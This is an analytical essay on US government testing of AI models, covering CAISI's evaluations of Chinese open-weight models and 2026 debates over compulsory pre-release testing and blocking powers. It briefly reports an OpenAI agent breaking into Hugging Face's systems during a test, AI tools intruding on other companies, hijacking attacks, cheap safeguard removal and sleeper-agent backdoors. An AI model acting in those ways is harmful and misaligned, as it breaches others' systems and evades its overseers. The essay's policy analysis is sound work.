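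CAISI (2026) explained how it converted DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores on many tests into a lag in months. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and models the probability that the model solves the task as σ(θᵢ − δⱼ). The logistic function σ equals 50% when ability matches difficulty and approaches 100% as ability increases further. CAISI fits these values to all the results and puts ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

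The lag is how long ago the best American models performed at the same level. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 matched models that were about two months old, but in CAISI's tests it matched GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. The difference came mostly from a few tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The two models scored nearly the same in mathematics. CAISI gives five subject areas equal weight, so a different choice of subjects would produce a different lag.

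GLM-5.2 did better on security than the DeepSeek models of 2025. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, but it resisted custom-made attacks less well than closed American models did. It refused most openly malicious hacking questions but never refused to build working attacks on software when the request did not sound malicious. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI called this record "mixed".

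CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills to be similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. According to Import AI (2026), Clark's newsletter, the UK institute independently found that the closest match across 70 narrow cyber tests was also Opus 4.6, which is 4.3 months older than GLM-5.2. This agreement makes the estimate more credible.

Kimi K3 was stronger still. It completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network once in ten attempts and averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, it scored 32%. It never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

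These comparisons may already be out of date. In September 2026, an American frontier developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (now Z.ai) could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the CCP (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The report's foreword does not name the developer. NIST also identified Zhipu's model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. In July, the earlier GLM-5.2 had scored only 21% on ExploitBench, against 57% for Mythos Preview. There appears to be no public CAISI evaluation of the newer model, so outsiders cannot tell how far NIST's finding supports the developer's comparison.

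### From a bad result to a restriction

The House report compares Chinese models with Huawei equipment and DJI drones, which Washington tried to remove only after Americans already depended on them. Models are harder to trace because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. The committees consulted frontier developers, but the foreword does not attribute particular recommendations to them.

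Feng (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source*, described a dispute in Silicon Valley that July over whether to ban Chinese open-source models. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) made a good practical argument against a ban: attackers elsewhere could still download the models, while American researchers could not. Hugging Face had just used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to defend itself after an unreleased OpenAI agent broke into its systems during a test.

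That argument is strongest against a ban meant to stop hackers. A government might still bar an easily hijacked model from its own offices or a power grid, where the danger is to the user. Remler's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) rejects both banning advanced Chinese models and ignoring their risks. CAISI's results are useful for a policy between the two because they show which uses are risky, though not how much risk a buyer should accept.

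### Who gains from the verdict

An unfavorable report on a cheap Chinese model helps competing American companies. The Internet Governance Project's *OpenAI's Manifesto* (2025) accused OpenAI of presenting "protectionist policies in democratic garb". Chinese commentators made a similar complaint about Amodei. One WeChat account translated in ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek* warned against people who used AI safety "as a shield to enforce technological hegemony". Platformer observed that OpenAI and Meta were both citing DeepSeek to support policies they had wanted before they heard of it.

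Mahmood told the House committee on the CCP in written testimony that Google, Anthropic and xAI have also accused Chinese companies of "distillation attacks", in which fraudulent accounts collect a model's answers to train a competing model. A developer with this complaint has reason to want its Chinese rivals restricted regardless of what safety tests find.

The companies' commercial interest does not make their findings false, but it is a good reason for a public body to repeat their tests, as Anthropic and OpenAI proposed. CAISI's reports have included results favorable to Chinese models, such as GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking and V4's low cost. But CAISI is not neutral, since its official duties include defending American technology abroad, and Lutnick presented its first report as a national victory.

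### The choice of comparison

The 2025 claim that DeepSeek cost more than American models depended on one comparison. CAISI found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. iHLS reported that the American model was GPT-5-mini, the smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5. A larger American model might well have cost more than V3.1. CAISI's choice was still reasonable, because buyers will look for the cheapest model that performs as well as they need.

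CAISI published the rule it used to select American models for comparison in the V4 report. The rule excluded models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (the small unit of text by which companies charge), which left only GPT-5.4 mini. Removing the expensive American models made the cost comparison harder for V4, but V4 still cost less on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53% below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% above. These figures use the developers' listed prices, so they do not measure what a company would pay to run V4 on its own chips.

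Safeguards are harder to compare. In the GLM-5.2 report, the American models ran with the filters their companies use for the public, while the Chinese models ran without added filters. CAISI defends this by saying that people would encounter the models this way if they ran the Chinese ones themselves. But the test then partly measures the difference between a closed service and an open download. All the American models in these safeguard tests were closed. An American open-weight model such as gpt-oss, which CAISI had tested in 2025, would have helped to separate the effect of openness from that of Chinese development.

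### Online services and downloaded copies

OpenAI's warning about Chinese demands for user data applies mainly to DeepSeek's online service. The app sends users' words to DeepSeek's servers, and the House Select Committee on the CCP found in *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) that it passed data back to China. A company that runs the downloaded model on its own machines does not have to send DeepSeek anything.

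Other risks remain when users download a model, because political slant and weak resistance to hijacking are in the model itself. Anyone who downloads it can also remove its safeguards. The House report puts the cost of doing this to Zhipu's newest model at a few thousand dollars of computing. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards therefore measured only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts.

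CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on servers it controlled, so its findings on them apply most directly to downloaded copies. It warned in the GLM-5.2 report that the companies' own services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. An online service might add filters that block more attacks, or censor more topics.

OpenAI also wanted the government to look for back doors in Chinese models. CAISI's duties include finding them, but it does not say in its main published findings on Chinese models whether it found any. Such a search may well miss a back door. Clark told the House that Anthropic's research on "sleeper agents", models trained to hide bad behaviour until a trigger appears, showed that some risks are difficult to test for.

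### What outsiders can check

Anyone with enough computing power can repeat much of CAISI's work on the Chinese models because their weights are public. CAISI has published its software settings, its limits on each attempt and descriptions of its benchmarks. Several of the benchmarks are public, including ExploitBench. Repeating the tests is worthwhile because even the official results vary slightly. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint report on Kimi K3.

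Outsiders cannot repeat the private tests, which include PortBench, the hijacking test and the biology questions. This is a serious limitation because these tests produced some of the most damaging results for Chinese models. Clark's argument for secrecy is sound, but secrecy requires the public to trust CAISI. CAISI could address this by letting a few independent researchers inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement. It chose the benchmarks for V4 before it saw the results, which reduces the risk that it picked tests to suit a conclusion.

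The American side of the comparison is harder to check. For capability tests, CAISI used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that lacked the usual outer filters and are not available to ordinary customers. The joint report on Kimi K3 gave averages for the leading American models, including 76.2% on ExploitBench. Shen (2026) described those models as unnamed in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

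CAISI gave some American models the same tests and published their scores. In the GLM-5.2 report, for example, GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of a set of difficult hacking challenges and GLM-5.2 solved 39.3%. But the American scores are included only for comparison, and there appears to be no public CAISI report devoted to GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview. Officials had reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its evaluations, yet it published the reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 the following month. Either the instruction allowed exceptions or officials applied it only to American models.

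## Whether testing should be compulsory

CAISI can download an open-weight Chinese model without permission, but it can test an unreleased American model only if the developer agrees. In 2026, officials, members of Congress and some developers began to argue about whether such testing should be compulsory.

Compulsory testing is a smaller step than licensing, although opponents often treat them as the same thing. A testing duty requires a developer to let the government examine a model before release, while a licensing system also requires the developer to get permission to release it. OpenAI proposed that Congress require testing without requiring permission.

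### The order Trump postponed in May

The White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the Oval Office on May 21, 2026, to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that officials called off the signing about three hours beforehand, when some of the guests were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

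Under the draft, developers could have submitted their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. SiliconANGLE (2026) gave the period as "at least" 90 days, which would have ruled out the shorter periods, such as a week, that "up to" allowed.

Either way, companies could have declined. The leaked draft that Frazier and Rozenshtein relied on ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and the version Trump signed in June kept those words. The main objection was to what the draft might become.

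### Who objected

The clearest objection came from David Sacks, an investor who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March. Sacks still attended briefings on the order that week and reportedly indicated he would not oppose voluntary testing, but he phoned Trump on the morning of the ceremony. According to a Politico story that Kahn summarises, Sacks feared that voluntary vetting would work like a licensing system in practice and slow releases, and that a future administration could easily make it mandatory.

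The role of two frontier developers is less certain. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reported that Musk, who runs xAI, and Meta's Zuckerberg had helped persuade the White House to drop the order. The Washington Post gave a similar account. Musk called that report "false", saying he still did not know what was in the order and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta also said Zuckerberg spoke with Trump after that decision, according to The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order* (2026).

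Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg all spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. It did not say whether Trump had already made up his mind when he spoke to Musk and Zuckerberg, so the report doesn't establish that they influenced him. They probably had some influence, because several outlets had sources who blamed them, but none of these accounts quotes either man objecting.

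OpenAI and Anthropic had both indicated that they favoured the voluntary system, according to Kahn, and a source told Semafor the same about OpenAI.

A company could support the order and still want a shorter review. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reported that unnamed AI companies had joined Sacks in warning that a 90-day review was too burdensome for such a fast-moving industry. Their concern was reasonable, since a three-month wait could have used up much of a closed model's commercial lead. In 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models were only four to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability.

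An industry source also warned Axios that a company giving Washington a model for 90 days might be unable to share it with allied countries that wanted to run their own tests. The worry proved justified in September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK institute new models until American officials had reviewed them.

### What Trump signed on June 2

White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross revived the order, according to WIRED. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the administration that models were becoming more powerful and that it could not delay an order forever. Trump approved the new version on June 1, when he felt that enough of the industry would accept 30 days. He signed it in private the next day, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump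 signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026).

Some people in the negotiations wanted mandatory testing. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) did not name them, but reported that Sacks had secured both the shorter period and a voluntary framework. Outside the industry, Steve Bannon and dozens of other Trump supporters had signed a letter days before the postponed ceremony asking him to require tests. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, 79% wanted the government to test models before release.

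Under the order published by the White House, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom they choose together with the government. The public would normally get the model after that, though news reports generally described the 30 days as coming before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the trusted partners can have the model before the public does. It also sets no minimum for the government's own access, so a company that gave officials two days would still be taking part.

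The main developers welcomed the order. Altman said it "gets the balance right" and Google's Kent Walker called it "an important step forward", according to TechRadar's *New Trump executive order*. Anthropic said it looked forward to working with the White House.

Companies had practical reasons to take part even without a legal duty. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, noted that the order has no penalties for staying out, but warned that companies that stayed out might find it harder to win government contracts, get early access to federal cybersecurity resources or become trusted partners. In May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) had described the leading developers as cooperating partly "to avoid more draconian steps". Only weeks after the order, the government asked OpenAI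 to restrict GPT-5.6, which showed how much pressure officials could apply without a law.

### OpenAI's plan for required evaluations

OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal framework on June 3, the day after the signing. In March 2025 the company had wanted participation in government testing to be "purely voluntary and optional", but the blueprint asked policymakers to require it. Chris Lehane said no lab should be "making that decision unilaterally", according to *OpenAI diverges from White House on AI* (2026).

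The duty would apply to "the most capable frontier models" before their public release. OpenAI did not suggest a threshold, so lawmakers or CAISI would have to set one. They would also have to decide how much a developer could change a model before it needed another evaluation. Developers update their models often, so testing every update would overwhelm CAISI, but if few were tested, a company could add a dangerous ability in an update that nobody checked.

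CAISI would examine what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains in the product as customers would use it. It could then recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to make them and when to launch. OpenAI said CAISI's role is "not to approve or block deployments". Lehane said in June that it was too early to discuss requiring government approval.

The plan would require the developer to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. Publicity would be the main pressure on a company that ignored a bad result. Publishing the findings would also be a change, because officials had reportedly just told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. The House bill on CAISI would let a company keep the information it supplied out of CAISI's reports.

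OpenAI proposed a legal deadline for CAISI to finish testing but did not specify a number of days. If CAISI missed it because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty.

OpenAI also wanted federal agencies to ban frontier systems from government-owned computers and devices unless the systems had undergone a "recognized safety evaluation". In sensitive settings, agencies would also not be allowed to buy products that relied on unevaluated models. This rule could affect Chinese developers, which are unlikely to submit their models to CAISI before release but may want American customers.

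The deadline and the purchasing rule work poorly together. If CAISI missed the deadline, a company could lawfully sell its model to the public but perhaps not to the government, because the model would be unevaluated. The company would then have a reason to wait for CAISI or find another evaluator. OpenAI did not specify whose evaluations the government should recognise.

| | June 2 order | OpenAI's blueprint |
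|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | No | Yes, once CAISI has enough capacity |
| Which models? | Those above a secret threshold for cyber capabilities | The "most capable", with no threshold given |
| How long would the government have? | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | A period set by law, with no length given |
| Must anyone publish the findings? | No | Yes, the developer |
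| Could the tester forbid a release? | No | No |

In its blueprint, OpenAI asked for compulsory tests and opposed only compulsory approval. That is hard to reconcile with The Next Web's interpretation of Altman's appeal to Congress in June as an attempt to keep testing voluntary.

### A duty that depends on the tester's capacity

A developer could launch once the deadline passed, so the testing duty would be weaker if CAISI were slow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says the gate "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

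Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who observed that developers had recently released six models within three months. Under the earlier assumptions for a $10 million budget, CAISI could complete 15 evaluations a year, or just under four in three months, so at least two of the six models would be released without a finished evaluation. The example also assumes that each evaluation takes six weeks. If Congress copied the 30 days in Trump's order, CAISI would have to run shorter tests or miss every deadline.

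Developers could add to the delay without breaking any rule. When the two institutes tested o1 in 2024, the version they received had trouble using software tools, and testers had to work around this problem. If the testing period began when a developer sent a model, fixing such problems would leave less time for testing. Congress could avoid this by starting the period only when testers had a working version and the documents they needed.

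OpenAI's best answer to the criticism is that its blueprint would introduce the duty only after CAISI had "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity", and it asked policymakers to provide funding, staff and classified computing first. This would keep Congress from assigning the whole job to an unprepared office. But OpenAI did not propose a way to decide when CAISI was ready, so a company that disliked the duty could argue every year that it wasn't. The condition also doesn't address a later budget cut or a sudden increase in launches.

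A deadline still makes sense because, without one, an underfunded office could hold up a model indefinitely just by being slow, which would amount to a blocking power that Congress never voted for. American merger law offers a possible compromise. Companies planning a large merger generally have to wait 30 days after notifying the authorities, who can extend the wait by asking for more information. CAISI could similarly get one extension if it explained why it needed more time.

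### The August framework

Trump's order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary system. While they worked on it, the government was already testing models, and OpenAI found the process unpredictable. In July, Lehane objected to "an undefined federal process".

Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the administration had finalised its cyber tests by August 3. The announcement came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. The White House invited Anthropic to a meeting about the tests the next day, and The Information reported that it had also invited OpenAI and Google. Altman had visited the White House the week before to discuss the tests and OpenAI's upcoming models.

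The official who confirmed the news did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report the results. As of September 10, the White House still had not published the framework (CBS News, 2026).

Some of this secrecy was planned from the start, since the order called for a classified benchmark. There are good reasons to keep test questions secret, but an attacker would probably learn little from knowing how long the review takes, what kind of model access the government wants or what happens after a poor result. A smaller developer approaching the frontier would need to know these things to prepare.

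A compulsory system would probably have to be more open, because it would be hard to penalise a company for breaking a rule it could not read. Congress could publish the developer's duties, the deadline and the penalties and still keep the benchmark classified.

### OpenAI's request to Congress in September

On September 9, OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before adjourning. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments". Lehane cited the capabilities of OpenAI's Astra model and early evidence that AI was speeding up research. OpenAI was also lobbying Congress privately, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026).

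The request was more urgent than the June blueprint but less specific about government testing. Lehane listed "common testing and independent-assessment requirements" along with rules on cybersecurity and incident reporting, and referred readers to the blueprint for details. He did not mention CAISI, the deadline or the limit on CAISI's power to stop a release. He also wrote that OpenAI expected to support bills that "materially" raised the safety bar, even if they were not exactly what it would have designed. This allowed OpenAI to accept a stronger law than it had proposed in June but did not commit it to doing so.

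The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reported that OpenAI also wanted the law to require an alignment evaluation before deployment. Lehane's post mentions such an evaluation only as an internal step OpenAI had introduced for Astra. He did want the law to require developers to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour.

The administration continued to prefer voluntary arrangements. At the end of September, it announced its accord with the industry. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) described the accord as "a voluntary framework for self-regulation". At the event, the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

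Congress has since moved closer to compulsion. When OpenAI made its request, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bill that IAPP's sources considered the only realistic chance of passing AI safety legislation before the November elections. By December 4, three other proposals were under discussion, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet*:

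- the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act
- a revised version of Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act

All three would set up evaluations of advanced models under a new regulator in the Commerce Department. They go further than OpenAI's blueprint because they would also let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would require tests even before a company used a model internally, although most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months. This Congress ends in early January, about a month from now, so OpenAI is unlikely to get a law by the date it wanted.

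### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Anthropic also wanted some tests to be compulsory by June 2026. The other four developers have been less clear.

Google asked for voluntary tests in March 2025, and Walker praised a voluntary order in June 2026. Google's policy paper that month proposed a new standards body funded largely by industry. Google did not ask for a legal duty to submit models in any of these statements, though they do not show that it would oppose one.

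Microsoft signed voluntary testing agreements in May 2026. By July its president, Brad Smith, was calling Washington's AI policy "regulation without transparent or complete rules", according to a Fortune headline. A published law with a deadline would partly address his complaint, but so would a clearer voluntary framework.

Meta appears the most reluctant. It had no testing agreement when the White House began pressing it in June, and Zuckerberg reportedly lobbied against the May order, though Meta disputes the timing of his call. But Meta said it hoped to sign an agreement, and Zuckerberg could have opposed that order without opposing every testing law.

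xAI signed an agreement with CAISI about two weeks before Trump postponed the order. Musk's denial leaves his view of the order unknown, since he said he did not know what was in it. Neither xAI nor Meta immediately answered Axios' questions at the time.

### Whether compulsory tests favour large firms

The Next Web was suspicious of OpenAI's September request because well-resourced developers already did everything on its list. It argued that if the list became law, a large company would comply easily, while a smaller one would need a new department.

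OpenAI proposed limiting the rules to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" that develop the most capable systems. Startups and researchers working far from the frontier would be exempt, which would remove most of the burden on small companies. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can also afford to have it tested, especially if CAISI does the work at public expense.

Waiting for a test could still hurt a new competitor more than an established one. OpenAI can keep selling its current model while CAISI examines the next, but a newcomer with only one product earns nothing until it launches. Allowing release if CAISI misses its deadline would keep the newcomer from waiting indefinitely, but the purchasing rule OpenAI proposed could then exclude the newcomer's unevaluated model from government work.

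OpenAI and Anthropic have the further advantage of knowing what to expect from the testers, because they have worked with the US institute since 2024 and helped it develop its methods. Frazier and Rozenshtein also warned that officials who helped choose trusted partners under a benchmark hidden from the public could "pick winners and losers". Both problems already exist in the voluntary system, and published rules would reduce them.

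Press accounts say the leaders of Meta and xAI opposed the May order, though both dispute this. OpenAI and Anthropic, which supported it, had been working with the institute for almost two years, while xAI had just signed its first agreement and Meta had none. This suggests that government testing doesn't simply favour rich companies, and that companies already used to testing may gain an advantage over large rivals as well as small ones. But four companies are too few to establish a pattern.

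Compulsory testing would also remove a disadvantage for companies that cooperate. Frazier and Rozenshtein point out that under a voluntary system, a developer that takes part launches later than one that refuses. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have a commercial reason to want the same rule for everyone. Their self-interest doesn't make the rule a bad one, since the public also loses if the least careful developer gets to market first.

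OpenAI asked for more than it was already doing. Its blueprint would require all covered developers to publish the government's findings and their own responses. OpenAI has described selected flaws that testers found and it fixed, which reveals much less than a full account of each evaluation would.

The exemption for small developers will be harder to maintain as the technology spreads. If Congress requires testing above a fixed level of dangerous capability, smaller companies will cross that level as they catch up with today's leading models. If the requirement covers only the few most advanced models at any time, a small developer could release a model as dangerous as last year's frontier without a test. Lehane wanted capability-based rules that would apply to only a handful of companies, but he also predicted that open models would "increasingly approach today's frontier".

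## Whether the government may block a release

OpenAI's blueprint of early June 2026 left the final decision on every launch to the developer. On June 10, on a web page titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic called for the government to have authority "beyond what exists in current law or in existing proposals in Congress" to block or deter dangerous releases. Axios wrote that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was then seriously considering.

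### What would let an agency act

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework would cover only large developers, meaning companies that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A smaller company would be exempt even if its model were dangerous. Anthropic suggested that lawmakers might eventually need a threshold based on what a model can do.

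Covered developers would test their models for the four risks Anthropic had listed: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. They would publish a system card, which describes a model's abilities and safeguards, with each major release, and a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would review this work. A government agency, which Anthropic did not name, would then read the documents and look for any of four violations:

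1. The developer has not completed and published a required system card, risk report or independent evaluation.
2. The evaluator was unqualified or had too much of an interest in the result.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do a proper evaluation.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found that the developer's models, "as deployed", pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards working.

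Most of this list concerns procedure, which makes it easier to enforce, because a court can tell whether a report exists much more easily than whether a model is dangerous. The rule on time and access could also be powerful, because a developer that gave its evaluator three days with a complicated model might violate it even if the evaluator found nothing wrong.

The agency could seek fines for releasing models with inadequately controlled risks, or a ban on further releases until the developer corrected the violation. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on the use of models already on the market. For a company with billions in revenue, a ban on its next model would probably hurt more than a fine, because competitors would keep releasing theirs.

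Anthropic's proposed framework would let developers launch a model without the agency's permission, and it has no waiting period for the agency to examine the finished model. Because developers would publish the system card with the model, the agency might first read about a danger on launch day.

### Protection against a hostile or careless agency

Anthropic offered lawmakers several ways to keep the agency from abusing its power. One is to require the agency to sue for a remedy rather than impose it directly. For cases where a catastrophe is imminent, Congress could allow a temporary order that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it, or could expedite the lawsuits.

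The agency would also have to hold all models of equivalent capability to the same standard, and a developer could challenge a remedy through an accelerated court process.

The most debatable safeguard would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of a model's risk. It could act only on the four violations, so it would need either an adverse finding from the developer or the evaluator, or a failure of procedure. This would make it hard for an official to punish a company for political reasons by declaring its model dangerous.

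However, it would limit how the government could use information that only it has. Suppose a government laboratory used classified information to show that a model could help with a biological weapon, while a private evaluator without clearance found nothing. The agency would have no violation to act on, unless it could argue that the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access. Anthropic's framework could solve this by letting a government body eventually take over the evaluator's job, so that the body's finding would count as the independent evaluation. Until then, the agency might be unable to act on the government's best evidence.

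### Amodei's firmer version

Anthropic recommended the duties to test, publish and hire evaluators, along with penalties for lying about them. It presented the framework's four violations, the remedies and the safeguards only as "possible approaches" that lawmakers could combine as they chose. It wrote that there should ultimately be a way to "block or deter" dangerous releases, but that lawmakers could start with something lighter. Congress could claim to have followed this advice by adopting only fines, because a fine may deter a release without blocking it.

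Anthropic's chief executive was less tentative that day in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay with the same title as the company's page. Amodei (2026) compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if made carelessly. He wanted an equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration for AI. Models would have to pass technical tests and audits, and "their release should be blocked or reversed" if they did not meet high safety standards.

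Amodei wrote that he had not asked for this sooner because in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. A detailed law, he argued, could easily have created useless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required developers to disclose their safety practices. By 2026 he thought that Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills had made the danger clear enough to justify binding rules.

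The aviation comparison supports a stronger system than the one in the framework. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the regulator certifies the design, whereas the agency Anthropic proposes would act only after finding a violation. Aviation regulators also have engineering standards developed over decades. AI testers still disagree about how to measure uplift, so an official who had to certify every model would often have to guess.

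Amodei also wanted the power to cover only the four risks, rely on an outside assessment and include protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". He told ABC News that the government should be able to block unsafe technology "in a narrow way" (Leath, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*). But he left open the possibility of harsher rules if AI systems came to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft.

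### What the Commerce Department did two days later

On June 12, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). These export controls led the company to take both models offline for everyone.

The government thus already had a crude way to take a model off the market without an AI law or any of the protections Anthropic had just proposed. Export controls do not require officials to persuade a judge first, and the department did not have to show that it was treating equivalent models equally.

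Export controls were also poorly suited to be a safety measure. They restrict who gets a technology, so they could not directly stop an American criminal from using Fable. They worked as a general ban only because Anthropic had no quick way to tell American users from foreign ones. A developer with better identity checks could have continued to serve Americans.

### The draft bill that leaked in October

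By autumn Anthropic had turned its ideas into a draft law and was circulating it in Congress. Politico published the confidential text on October 16. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

The draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), which summarises Politico's report. Automated research, the fourth risk in the June framework, is not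 a ground for blocking.

To block a release, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the department would need to make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had said. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, so the judge would weigh the evidence afresh instead of accepting an expert body's reasonable conclusion. The court would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

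The October dollar and casualty figures attracted the headlines, but other changes are more important. The figures were not really new, because they come from California law, and Anthropic had recommended in June that catastrophic risk be defined in line with that law.

| | Framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How serious must the risk be? | "Significant" | Foreseeable and imminent |
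| Can a failure of procedure justify a ban? | Yes, on further models | Not among the reported grounds |
| What does an evaluator's adverse finding do? | It establishes a violation | It may support the case, but Commerce must prove the danger itself |
| Who decides? | A court, if Congress chooses that safeguard | A federal court |

"Imminent" is the most important word in the draft. A model may make a disaster much more likely over the next two years without making one likely next week. An agency could act on such a risk under the framework, but might well fail if it tried to do so under the draft.

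### The critics' case

Hashim argued that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Part of this criticism concerns the states, because the draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and would keep state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the text made him "viscerally angry", concluded that a court order against a frontier model would probably be harder to get under the draft than under existing law.

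In June Anthropic told Congress not to override state laws unless the federal system was at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework. If critics are right that the government could almost never use the blocking power, the draft does not meet Anthropic's condition.

Calvin also objected that the court would have to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it on sale. The criticism is fair, but the omission may matter less than it appears. Commerce could not win without proving a danger to more than 50 people or $1 billion in property, so the judge would already have evidence of the danger to the public. Requiring the judge to consider the developer's losses would still help the developer in a close case.

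Other complaints were about who would make later changes. Under the proposal, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe, so any stronger rule would need another act of Congress. Nat Purser of AVERI told Hashim that a law overriding state rules should at least create "a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time". This is a serious objection to a law about AI, and the weakness is odd in a proposal from Anthropic, whose chief executive had complained in June that legislation moves too slowly for the technology.

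Hashim did find the draft an improvement over the FRONTIER Act. He praised its provisions on company security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research.

### Anthropic's defence

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied on social media within days. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that federal policymakers had wanted to see the framework in legal language and that Anthropic had shared the resulting draft with a few congressional offices. He added that the draft did not contain everything the company would like in law.

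He said that the power to halt a model was substantial and that courts should apply a meaningful standard to prevent abuse, but he accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical dangers. He defended the casualty and damage figures as existing California standards, but conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

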